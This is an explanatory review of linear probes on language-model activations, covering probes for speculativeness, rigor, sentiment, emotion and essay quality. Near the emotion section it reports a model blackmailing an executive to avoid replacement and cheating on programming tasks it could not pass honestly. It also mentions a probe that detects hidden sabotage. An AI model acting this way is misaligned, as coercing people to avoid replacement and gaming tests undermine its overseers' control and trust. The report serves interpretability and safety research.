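# Linear probes for subjective qualities of text, such as speculativeness and rigor

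## What a linear probe measures and what makes a quality subjective

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers to learn whether those numbers carry information about some property of a text. The property may be a plain fact, such as whether the text is in English or French, or a matter of judgement, such as how speculative or rigorous the text is. Probes for matters of judgement are as easy to build as any other but harder to interpret. For example, texts that readers find speculative tend to contain words like "perhaps" and "may", so a probe can do well by detecting only those words.

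Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each stage of a trained network without changing the network, and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the classifiers' error fell at almost every stage, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end.

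No stage of a network can add information about a picture that the picture lacked. Alain and Bengio say that the network instead rearranges the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A printout of an image file's raw bytes contains more information than the picture does, but a person can quickly spot a lion only in the picture. So a probe measures how accessible a property has become inside the model, rather than whether the information exists at all.

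### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn updates every token's list, using information from the tokens before it. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token, and in current models it usually contains thousands of numbers.

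Giving each text a single score requires choosing which activation to use. Many researchers use the last token's, and *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* explains why with the sentence "The earth is round". Information in these models flows only forward, so only the activation for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. The alternative is to average over all tokens. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, tried both on rhetorical questions, which people ask to persuade rather than to learn something. With their simplest probe, the two methods did about equally well in early layers, and the last token generally did better in deeper ones. Their texts averaged only 39 and 59 tokens, so the result may not carry over to essays.

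A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth that sorted unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model with 32 layers. In later layers, the information was either gone or in a form that a linear classifier could not use. Researchers therefore usually try many layers and pick the one that works best on texts kept out of the final test.

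### Fitting a direction

The builder of a probe starts from two sets of labelled texts, ideally contrastive examples: texts that differ in the target quality and in nothing else. Write $h(x)$ for the activation of text $x$. The simplest recipe, the difference-of-means probe, averages the activations of each set and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x).$$

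Here $\mu_{+}$ is the average activation for texts with the quality, and $\mu_{-}$ is the average for texts without it. The score $s(x)$ of a text is the sum of the numbers in its activation, each multiplied by its weight. The list of weights $w$ is called the direction because you can picture it as an arrow from one average to the other.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two speculative texts lie at (3,1) and (5,3), so their mean is (4,2). Two settled texts, whose claims stay within what is known, lie at (1,2) and (1,0), so their mean is (1,1). The probe's direction is the difference between the means, (4,2) − (1,1) = (3,1). The point halfway between the means, (2.5, 1.5), scores 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 9, which can serve as the threshold. A new text at (3,2) scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, which is above 9, so the probe classifies it as speculative.

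A logistic probe learns its weights by trial and correction instead. It turns the score into a probability,

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 or 0, and the sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The last term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. A probe on an activation with thousands of numbers has thousands of weights, so with only a few hundred training texts it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its performance on those texts is then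 not evidence that it has learned the quality.

Even with the same labels and model, the direction found for a quality depends partly on which of the two methods is used to find it. On questions from Twitter, Yao and colleagues found that logistic probes separated rhetorical from genuine questions better than difference-of-means probes did, but the two directions were only moderately similar (a cosine similarity mostly below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). Of the questions that either probe ranked in its most rhetorical fifth, only about a quarter were in that fifth for both.

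### Scoring texts the probe has not seen

The usual measure for a yes-or-no label is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To continue the example, suppose two held-out speculative texts score 11 and 7, and two settled ones score 8 and 4. The speculative text scores higher in three of the four speculative-settled pairs (11 is above 8 and 4, while 7 is above only 4), so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show where to draw the line between speculative and settled.

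For grades on a scale, such as essay marks from 1 to 6, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of texts that a person graded $i$ and the probe graded $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because of the square, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

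Both measures can overstate how well a probe works if the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. A harder test is transfer, the probe's performance on texts from a source or subject absent from its training. When Yao and colleagues trained probes on one social-media site and tested them on the other, AUROC was around 0.7 to 0.8, well above chance but below the 0.8 to 0.9 that their logistic probes reached when trained and tested on the same site.

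### Why a straight line might be enough

Using such a simple classifier relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. This idea goes back to word embeddings, an earlier technique that assigned each word a fixed list of numbers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a point closest to "queen", and that the step from "walk" to "walked" ran parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". *ThoughtProbe* (2025) cites later work that extends the hypothesis to truthfulness, morality and factual knowledge in large language models. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) describes attempts to detect honesty, gender bias and power seeking from activations.

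A successful probe is limited evidence that a model encodes a quality linearly, because it shows only that one direction separates the tested texts, and other directions might separate them equally well. *Activations as Features* (2025), a study of essay scoring, still described linear encoding of writing quality as an open question.

Another reason to keep probes simple, whether or not the hypothesis is true, is that a powerful classifier might work out the property itself from other information in the activations. Its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the model. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, surely you can too, but a clever friend's success doesn't show that you can. A linear probe's failure, however, is only weak evidence that the information is missing, just as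 a child's failure is weak evidence that an adult would fail.

### Speculativeness and rigor

Speculativeness is the degree to which a text's claims go beyond the support available for them. Rigor is the degree to which a text's methods and reasoning are sound and support its conclusions. Neither quality is defined by the text's wording, and the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

A text can be both speculative and rigorous. For example, a biologist who has seen a mechanism at work in two species might propose that it operates in all mammals, label the proposal a conjecture, explain the reasoning, and name the observation that would refute it. The text is rigorous, but it is also speculative because the claim goes far beyond the evidence. An advertisement with the flat, unsupported claim that a herbal tea cures insomnia is also highly speculative by the definition, even though it sounds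 confident, and it is not rigorous. It contains no hedges (words or phrases, such as "may", that weaken commitment to a claim), so a probe that had learned to detect hedges would get it wrong.

In real texts, too, the wording can suggest a quality that the text lacks. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes markers of performed hesitancy from markers of genuine grounding in evidence, and compares texts by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The density of performed markers was 0.114 in the models' texts, against 0.057 and 0.058 in the two human groups, and the models' extra hesitancy did not come with a matching amount of grounding. For rigor, *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes "pseudo-confirmatory" findings, where researchers explore their data, form a hypothesis from what they see, and write as if they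 had set out to test it. The resulting article can have all the vocabulary of a sound test, and its text may contain no sign that the hypothesis came after the data exploration, which is the flaw.

Speculativeness depends on the state of knowledge as well as on the text. "The continents move" was speculative in 1912 but is settled today. A probe could get such cases right only if the activations reflected what the model had learned about the subject.

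"Subjective" here means three things. First, the quality is graded. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on a dataset in which people rated the certainty of sentences from one to six. Second, the quality depends on the judge, since competent readers can give the same text different grades. Third, there is no answer key, so a probe's accuracy is its agreement with whoever supplied the labels. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) used peer review scores as a proxy for the *perceived* quality of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. The word "perceived" is needed because peer reviewers can favour well-known institutions and fashionable topics. These qualities are still not arbitrary, as few readers would dispute that the advertisement for the tea is less rigorous than the biologist's conjecture.

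### Decoding a quality, identifying it, and showing that the model uses it

It helps to separate three questions when a probe succeeds: whether a linear classifier can recover the labels from the activations, whether what it recovered is the target quality, and whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

Held-out accuracy measures only how well a probe can recover a label from a network's activations, and it can be high even when the network has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers still cut the error from 8% to 2%.

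It is harder to tell whether the probe has picked out the target. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements and reached accuracies between 72% and 97% on six datasets. When they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had relied on something that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth itself. A probe for speculativeness could fail in the same way, and the failure would be harder to catch because nobody can mechanically "negate" a speculative essay and know what label the result should have.

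Activations may carry information that no later layer uses. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink at the factory that printed it. A traveller navigates using only the information about the streets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, treats the possibility of unused information as the central limit of probing and describes two interventions that go beyond it.

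Ablation removes a direction or component from the activations, after which researchers check what the model can no longer do. To remove a direction they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

In the two-number example, the text at (3,2) scores 11 and the squared length of (3,1) is 10, so subtracting 1.1 × (3,1) gives (−0.3, 0.9), which scores exactly 0. If the model's output then gets worse at something that depends on speculativeness, the model was probably using the removed information. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

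Steering adds the direction instead of removing it: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $w = (3,1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, steering moves the settled mean (1,1) to (4,2), the speculative mean. If the model then writes more speculatively, that is evidence that the direction influences its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that steering can disturb several features at once and produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism. Large additions of almost any kind may change a model's output, so the effect needs to be compared with that of adding a random vector of the same length. According to *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), most earlier steering studies left that comparison out.

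How much it matters whether the model uses the direction depends on the probe's purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a difference-of-means probe that detected hidden bad behaviour in a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC above 0.99, though its builders had used only generic prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous, answered yes or no. Such a detector is useful whatever role the direction plays in the model, and so is software that flags speculative passages for an editor. But the editor does need to know what quality the probe has identified, because a detector of hedges would flag the biologist and pass the advertisement.

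A successful probe for a subjective quality then has three competing readings:

- The direction tracks the quality itself, so the probe should hold up when the wording changes and the quality stays the same.
- The direction tracks the wording that usually accompanies the quality, such as hedges for speculativeness or the vocabulary of statistics for rigor.
- The direction tracks something particular to the training examples, such as their source, length or layout. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* shows that task format alone can produce perfect accuracy.

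Mixtures are possible, and with real texts they are perhaps the likeliest outcome.

### The nearest published probes

No published probe appears to have been trained on readers' judgements of how speculative or how rigorous a text is. Software for spotting speculative sentences has existed in biomedicine since at least 2007, and *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks* (2026) continues that work. However, these systems are text classifiers, not probes on a language model's activations.

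The closest match by name is "speculative", one of 240 character traits in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that chatbots adopt. For each trait, a language model wrote pairs of instructions, one to encourage the trait and one to suppress it. The researchers collected responses under both, had each response scored from 0 to 100 for the trait, and subtracted the average activation of the suppressed responses from that of the encouraged ones. The result is a difference-of-means direction for speculativeness, or at least for what a model does when told to be speculative. The study used it to map how traits relate to one another and did not test whether it could sort texts written by others.

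Seto reports a probe that separates "factual" from "speculative" states with 99.5% accuracy in one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A question is labelled factual if the material in front of the model answers it, and speculative if the model would have to go beyond that material. This rule is close to the definition above and produces labels that can be checked. However, the probe is applied before the model has written anything, so it measures the model's position relative to a question rather than how far a finished text goes beyond its evidence. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) also applies probes at this point, to predict whether the coming answer will be correct.

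*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) deals with finished text. Its probes separate passages that a source document supports from those it does not. On news summaries, the best probe used Gemma-2-9B and reached an F1 score of 0.98 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as perfect). On a set of synthetic contradictions, the same model reached only 0.70. "Support" here means support from one given document, which is much narrower than support from a field of knowledge.

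There is even less evidence on rigor. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted directions for 385 personality traits and found that the main axis, which accounts for 37% of the variation, separates precision, knowledge and cognitive discipline from vagueness and superficiality. Rigor in a text is presumably related to precision and discipline in a person, but a precise and disciplined author can still run an unsound experiment. The evidence on whether probes can detect speculativeness and rigor therefore has to come from related qualities, mainly sentiment, style, writing quality, expressed uncertainty and wording associated with sound methods.

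## Sentiment as the strongest case for a single direction

Sentiment is how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards its subject. Like speculativeness, it is a matter of judgement, yet researchers have found a direction for it in many language models. A probe along that direction classifies texts well, and changing activations along it changes what the models write. Sentiment is therefore the best available evidence that one direction can capture a subjective quality. However, in a 2026 experiment, the direction accounted for less than a third of the typical difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart.

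### One unit in a network trained on reviews

The idea of a single sentiment direction predates today's language models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. The network had 4,096 units, each holding one number. When they fitted a logistic probe to these numbers, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, a single unit accounted for nearly all of its accuracy. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value during generation, the network produced reviews with the matching sentiment.

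Radford and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to predict characters represents sentiment because sentiment is an important part of a review and so helps with prediction. For example, a reviewer who has complained for two sentences will probably go on complaining.

Accuracy alone can't establish what the unit tracks. A conventional classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same reviews, less than half a percentage point below the sentiment unit, so a unit that only counted phrases like "wonderful" and "waste of money" might have done just as well. Distinguishing sentiment from its vocabulary requires other tests, and six years later researchers ran several on small language models.

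### Five methods, one direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, worked with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models, in sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. They built film reviews from a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each review the adjective and the verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and nothing else changed. They took the activations at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Two were the difference-of-means and logistic probes. The other three work as follows:

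- K-means ignores the labels, splits the activations into two clusters and takes the line between the clusters' centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) also ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that changes the model's answer most when the experimenters swap activations along it.

In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and below 0.03 with a random direction. This is closer agreement than Yao and colleagues found for rhetorical questions. The template is partly responsible, because when only one quality varies in the training texts, almost any method will find it, including the two that use no labels.

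Negation can show whether the direction tracks sentiment or just positive and negative words, which agreement between methods can't. For example, "doubt" is a negative word, but "don't doubt it" is reassuring. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples of this kind and compared the sentiment score at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In layer 1, "doubt" scored as negative. By layer 10, the score had changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method, which a word list couldn't produce. The sentiment direction therefore handled negation, which the truth probes that Yetman discusses failed to do, although 27 examples make a small test.

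Another check tested the K-means direction, which came from adjectives, on adverbs in sentences about how a traveller walked to a destination. In both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, accuracy was 50% at the input, no better than guessing. It rose to 84% by layer 6 of the small model and 95% by layer 11 of the medium one. The adjectives and adverbs therefore had no usable sentiment direction in common at the input, and the models' processing produced one. That is hard to explain if the direction only stores a list of the adjectives used to find it.

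The direction also seemed to work on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, even though it came from 60 English adjectives. But the researchers judged this by looking at coloured text, and they warn that such impressions can mislead.

### Swapping and removing the direction

To find out whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped activations between texts, a technique called patching. They ran a model on a positive text and a negative one, then replaced only the part of one activation that lay along the sentiment direction:

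$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (h' \cdot d)\,d.$$

Here $h$ is the activation for the original text, $h'$ is the activation for the text of opposite sentiment, and $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The part of the activation orthogonal to $d$ does not change. If the model's output flips from positive to negative, it depended on the component along $d$.

They tried this on their own template and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They made 460 pairs from the Treebank, using only phrases the model already classified correctly. The table compares the swaps with two tests that involve no intervention. The word test covers only words with extreme scores and uses labels from GPT-4.

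| Method | Words sorted correctly | Negations flipped | Template verdicts flipped | Treebank verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80% | 89% | 82% | 17.4% |
| Logistic probe | 89% | 100% | 86% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 78% | 96% | 73% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 78% | 73% | 12.3% |
| DAS | 86% | 96% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | – | – | 0% | 0.6% |

*GPT-2 small supplied the two left-hand results and Pythia-1.4B the two right-hand ones, at the best layer for each method.*

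The often-cited 53.5% comes from DAS, which trains directly on the model's answers. It is an impressive result for a direction learned from template sentences and applied at a single layer to real reviews. The two ordinary probes were mainly good at sorting words, and they flipped only about 17% of the Treebank verdicts. That is still nearly thirty times the rate for a random direction, so the probes had found something the model uses.

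DAS flipped fewer of the Treebank classifications when it could swap activations along two directions (49.0%) or three (39.4%) than when it was limited to one. The extra dimensions apparently fitted the template rather than sentiment in general.

Removing the direction had a larger effect. The researchers tested Pythia-2.8B on Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The remaining 24% of above-chance accuracy shows that the model also had information about sentiment outside the DAS direction.

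### Sentiment stored at punctuation

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, accuracy fell by 18 points to 82%. That is a loss of 36% of the above-chance accuracy, nearly half of the total effect of removing the direction.

They also replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removes everything specific to the review. This caused a 19-point drop, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction alone. So for this task, nearly everything the commas contributed lay along the sentiment direction. This is probably the clearest evidence in the study that one direction is enough.

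They propose that the model stores a summary of a clause's sentiment at the punctuation mark that closes it, and that later tokens draw on this summary as well as on the original words. They tested this with short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Swapping the information at the whole phrase about parties, including its two commas, reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two answers by 75%. Swapping it only at the words before the commas reduced the gap by 38%, and swapping it only at the commas reduced the gap by 37%.

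The summaries became more important as the distance between the preference and the question grew. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles between the two, then compared the effect of swapping the full stops with the effect of swapping the phrases before them. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no filler, 0.63 times with 10 tokens of filler, and 1.15 times with 22. The researchers also traced the components involved and found that GPT-2 small collected sentiment in a similar way at the second "movie" in the template.

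OpenAI's blog post on the work of Radford and colleagues, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), describes a similar result in their network. As the network processed a review complaining that nearly everything "got lost in the film", its sentiment unit moved towards negative after "lost" and moved further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

This affects which activations a probe should score. A probe applied only to emotional words would miss the summaries, while the result of applying it only to the last token depends on how much information about the text has reached that token.

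In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) compared probes on the last token with probes that combine all tokens, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained twelve kinds of classifier on film reviews. Linear classifiers on the last token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of all three models, but averaging over all tokens usually did better. For the smallest model on IMDB reviews, the best last-token probe reached 90.1%, and a logistic probe on the average reached 94.0%. The best input was often the average, highest and lowest values of each activation across the tokens, joined into one list. No single rule holds for every quality, since Yao and colleagues found that the last token was generally better in deeper layers for rhetorical questions.

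The same comparison shows that a model can encode sentiment without reporting it correctly when asked. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model whether IMDB reviews were positive or negative, it answered correctly 69% of the time, 25 percentage points below the probe on its activations. For the largest model, the gap was about one point. A probe for speculativeness could similarly outperform asking a small model directly, but there is less reason to expect this with a large model.

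Essays are harder to probe than one-sentence reviews. If each full stop mainly summarises its own sentence, the last token of a ten-page paper may reflect the closing sentence more than the whole paper. Radford and colleagues' network did worse on long documents, probably because its output depended mostly on the last few sentences. Averaging activations over the whole text, or over the ends of its sentences, is a sensible default until someone tests the alternatives on long documents.

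### A stable direction that explains a small share

All these studies leave open how much of sentiment the direction captures. This is hard to determine from natural text because positive and negative reviews also differ in topic and phrasing. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote their own texts for *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*.

The dataset starts from 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing its reservation times, each with a good outcome and a bad one. GPT-4o wrote up each outcome in eight ways, for a total of 3,536 texts: four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The versions of an outcome share the same sentiment but have little wording in common. In the formal version of the negative restaurant story, for example,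 patrons suffer from inadequate notification, while the children's version explains that the restaurant didn't tell everyone well.

For each event $s$ and each way of writing $u$, the researchers subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one:

$$\Delta_{s,u} = h(x^{+}_{s,u}) - h(x^{-}_{s,u}).$$

They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction and tested it on 33 others. They did this for three models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average difference for the new events pointed in nearly the same direction as the shared one, with median cosine similarities from 0.953 to 0.975. However, the shared direction accounted for only 17.2% to 30.1% of the squared length of the individual differences. After the researchers removed it, a typical difference still had 83% to 91% of its original length.

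These results can both be true, although they look contradictory. Suppose one event's difference is (2, 4) and another's is (2, −4). Their average is (2, 0), which lies along the first axis, so the shared direction appears to account for the whole difference. But in each individual difference, the first axis contributes only 2² = 4 of the squared length of 20, a share of 0.2. The rest lies along the second axis and has opposite signs in the two events, so averaging cancels it.

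With more events the cancellation gets better. If the shared direction holds a share $p$ of each squared difference, and the leftover parts are unrelated to one another, then the average of $n$ differences has a cosine similarity with the shared direction of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p\,n}}}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 33$, this gives 0.94. Each of the 33 events appeared in four tones or for four audiences, and counting all 132 differences as separate gives 0.985. The measured values lie between 0.94 and 0.985, so the high cosines are consistent with the low shares.

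The share doesn't measure a probe's accuracy. In the small example, the shared direction sorts every pair correctly, because both positive texts score higher than their negative twins. A share of 0.2 is also far more than the share of about 0.0002 that one direction would hold if the difference were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of the Llama model's activations.

The low share matters when a builder has few examples. By the same formula, one pair of texts would give a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the shared one, ten pairs would give 0.85, and 100 pairs would give 0.98. If all the pairs were formal, part of the leftover would not cancel at all, because the texts would have something in common besides sentiment.

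Du and colleagues showed that this last problem occurs. After removing the shared direction, they could still identify the tone or audience of a pair of texts from the remaining difference more often than with shuffled labels. The change from bad news to good news therefore differs slightly between formal and casual prose. This tone-dependent part fit in three dimensions.

They tested it by erasure. Removing the three tone dimensions estimated on the training events left 46% to 54% of the original tone signal in the new events, as measured by an average of three scores. The same procedure for audience left 54% to 64%. Removing three random dimensions left nearly all of the signal, and removing three dimensions fitted to shuffled labels left at least 97%. The shared sentiment component remained almost intact throughout.

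The researchers then removed any overlap with sentiment from the tone directions and used them to steer the Llama model. They asked it for a sentence in one tone, such as formal, while adding the direction for another, such as casual. A GPT-4o judge compared the results with four controls, including a random direction and the wrong tone, and preferred the steered sentence in 92.8% of comparisons. Of the 152 steered outputs, 150 kept the good or bad outcome that the prompt requested. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another company, judged the same sentences with nearly the same result.

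This steering result shows that tone and sentiment can change independently in this model. The tone directions came from comparing whole texts in different tones, averaged over good and bad outcomes, rather than from the leftover part of the sentiment differences, so the result doesn't show that the leftover part itself controls anything.

The study supports a single direction because the shared direction matches the average change in texts written for children, which a direction that merely followed the vocabulary of formal complaints should not do. But the shared direction came from all eight ways of writing together, so the study tested it on new events but not on new tones. The texts are also short and synthetic, and one model wrote them all. Using a different method, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* that sentiment vectors capture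 patterns that generalise, but that sentiment is only approximately linear.

### From sentiment to emotion, and from text to behaviour

Steering sentiment works both ways in small current models. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) took a difference-of-means direction for good news from two Qwen models and a Llama model. It reports that adding the direction to 50 neutral prompts made the average score more positive in all three models, and that subtracting it made 70% to 84% of the prompts more negative.

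The most detailed evidence from a large model concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in the activations on a set of neutral texts, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. This method is closely related to the difference-of-means probe.

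The 171 emotion directions varied most along an axis from bad to good. This axis accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The next axis accounted for 15% and roughly matched how intense the emotions are. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also found these two dimensions and argues that sentiment alone misses part of the structure. A sentiment direction by itself would put terror and gloom close together because both are negative.

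To check that the directions responded to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues used messages that differed only in one number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the model's reply, although no emotional word had changed. A similar test would suit speculativeness. "The trial enrolled 12,000 patients" supports a conclusion much more strongly than "The trial enrolled 12 patients", although neither sentence contains a hedge.

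They found another case of punctuation holding a summary in the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. Emotion scores at that colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion scores of the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the punctuation that ended the user's message. The colon reflected the coming reply more than the message before it, so a probe can measure different things even at neighbouring tokens.

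To test causal influence, the researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Emotions whose activation correlated with the model's preferences also tended to shift those preferences under steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions.

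Steering also changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports an experiment in which an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. On programming tasks that the model could not pass honestly, steering with "desperate" also increased cheating, sometimes without any emotional language in the output, so the direction affected more than emotional vocabulary.

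An emotion direction might still track something other than emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that stories about desperate people are also stories about desperate situations, and that the method can't separate the two. The Tylenol test doesn't answer this objection, because a larger dose changes both the situation and the emotion that fits it. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of the stories' settings may have influenced their directions. Steering shows that a direction affects a model's output, but researchers still name the direction based on the texts they chose.

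### Why sentiment is an easy case

Several things make sentiment easier to find than speculativeness or rigor is likely to be.

Sentiment is common in training text, and representing it helps a model predict what comes next. The network of Radford and colleagues was trained only on product reviews, which are written to give opinions. Its advantage shrank on other material. On Yelp reviews, which rate businesses, it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that counted phrases. It also had no particular advantage at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, a task closer to detecting speculativeness. Representing rigor probably helps less with prediction than representing sentiment does, since a sound study and an unsound one can continue in almost the same words.

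Many ordinary words also carry sentiment on their own. Tigges and colleagues needed only sixty adjectives to find a direction that worked on adverbs and real reviews, whereas no similar list of words could make an argument rigorous. However, a probe can use the sentiment of individual words to succeed even when the model has done little processing. When Di Palma and colleagues sorted short texts into six emotions, their best probe for the largest Llama model scored 87% at layer 0, the start of the network, where activations reflect little beyond the individual words.

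Finally, readers mostly agree on whether a text is positive or negative. Du and colleagues asked one person to check 80 of their comparisons, and that person found the intended sentiment preserved in all of them, though a single person's judgments can't show how much readers agree with each other. This agreement may not extend to the degree of sentiment, where the measured results are much weaker. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the probe of Radford and colleagues was 91.8% accurate at classifying text as positive or negative, but only 52.9% accurate at classifying it into five grades.

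## Probes for writing quality and style

Probes can predict the scores that people give to essays, even on writing assignments not in the training data. In the best results, however, the researchers first asked the model to evaluate the essay, so the probe may be detecting the evaluation they requested rather than a quality that the model represents whenever it processes a text. Probes for formality and other styles usually involve no such request, but many of them could succeed by detecting wording alone.

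### Marking essays on a new assignment

In *Activations as Features*, Chi and colleagues used eight sets of student essays, each responding to a different assignment. Human markers had given every essay an overall mark and most essays marks for traits such as content, organisation and conventions. The researchers trained probes on seven assignments and tested them on the eighth, repeating this with each assignment as the test. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by learning which facts or examples a good essay on one topic contains.

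They gave the model the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay from a particular perspective, such as its organisation. They then took activations at the last token. Each probe used the output of one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, rather than a whole layer's activation. Llama-2-7b has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so this required 1,024 probes.

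Because marks lie on a scale, the probes were ridge regressions, which choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - w \cdot h(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is the human mark, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 becomes 0.6. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights, as in the logistic probe.

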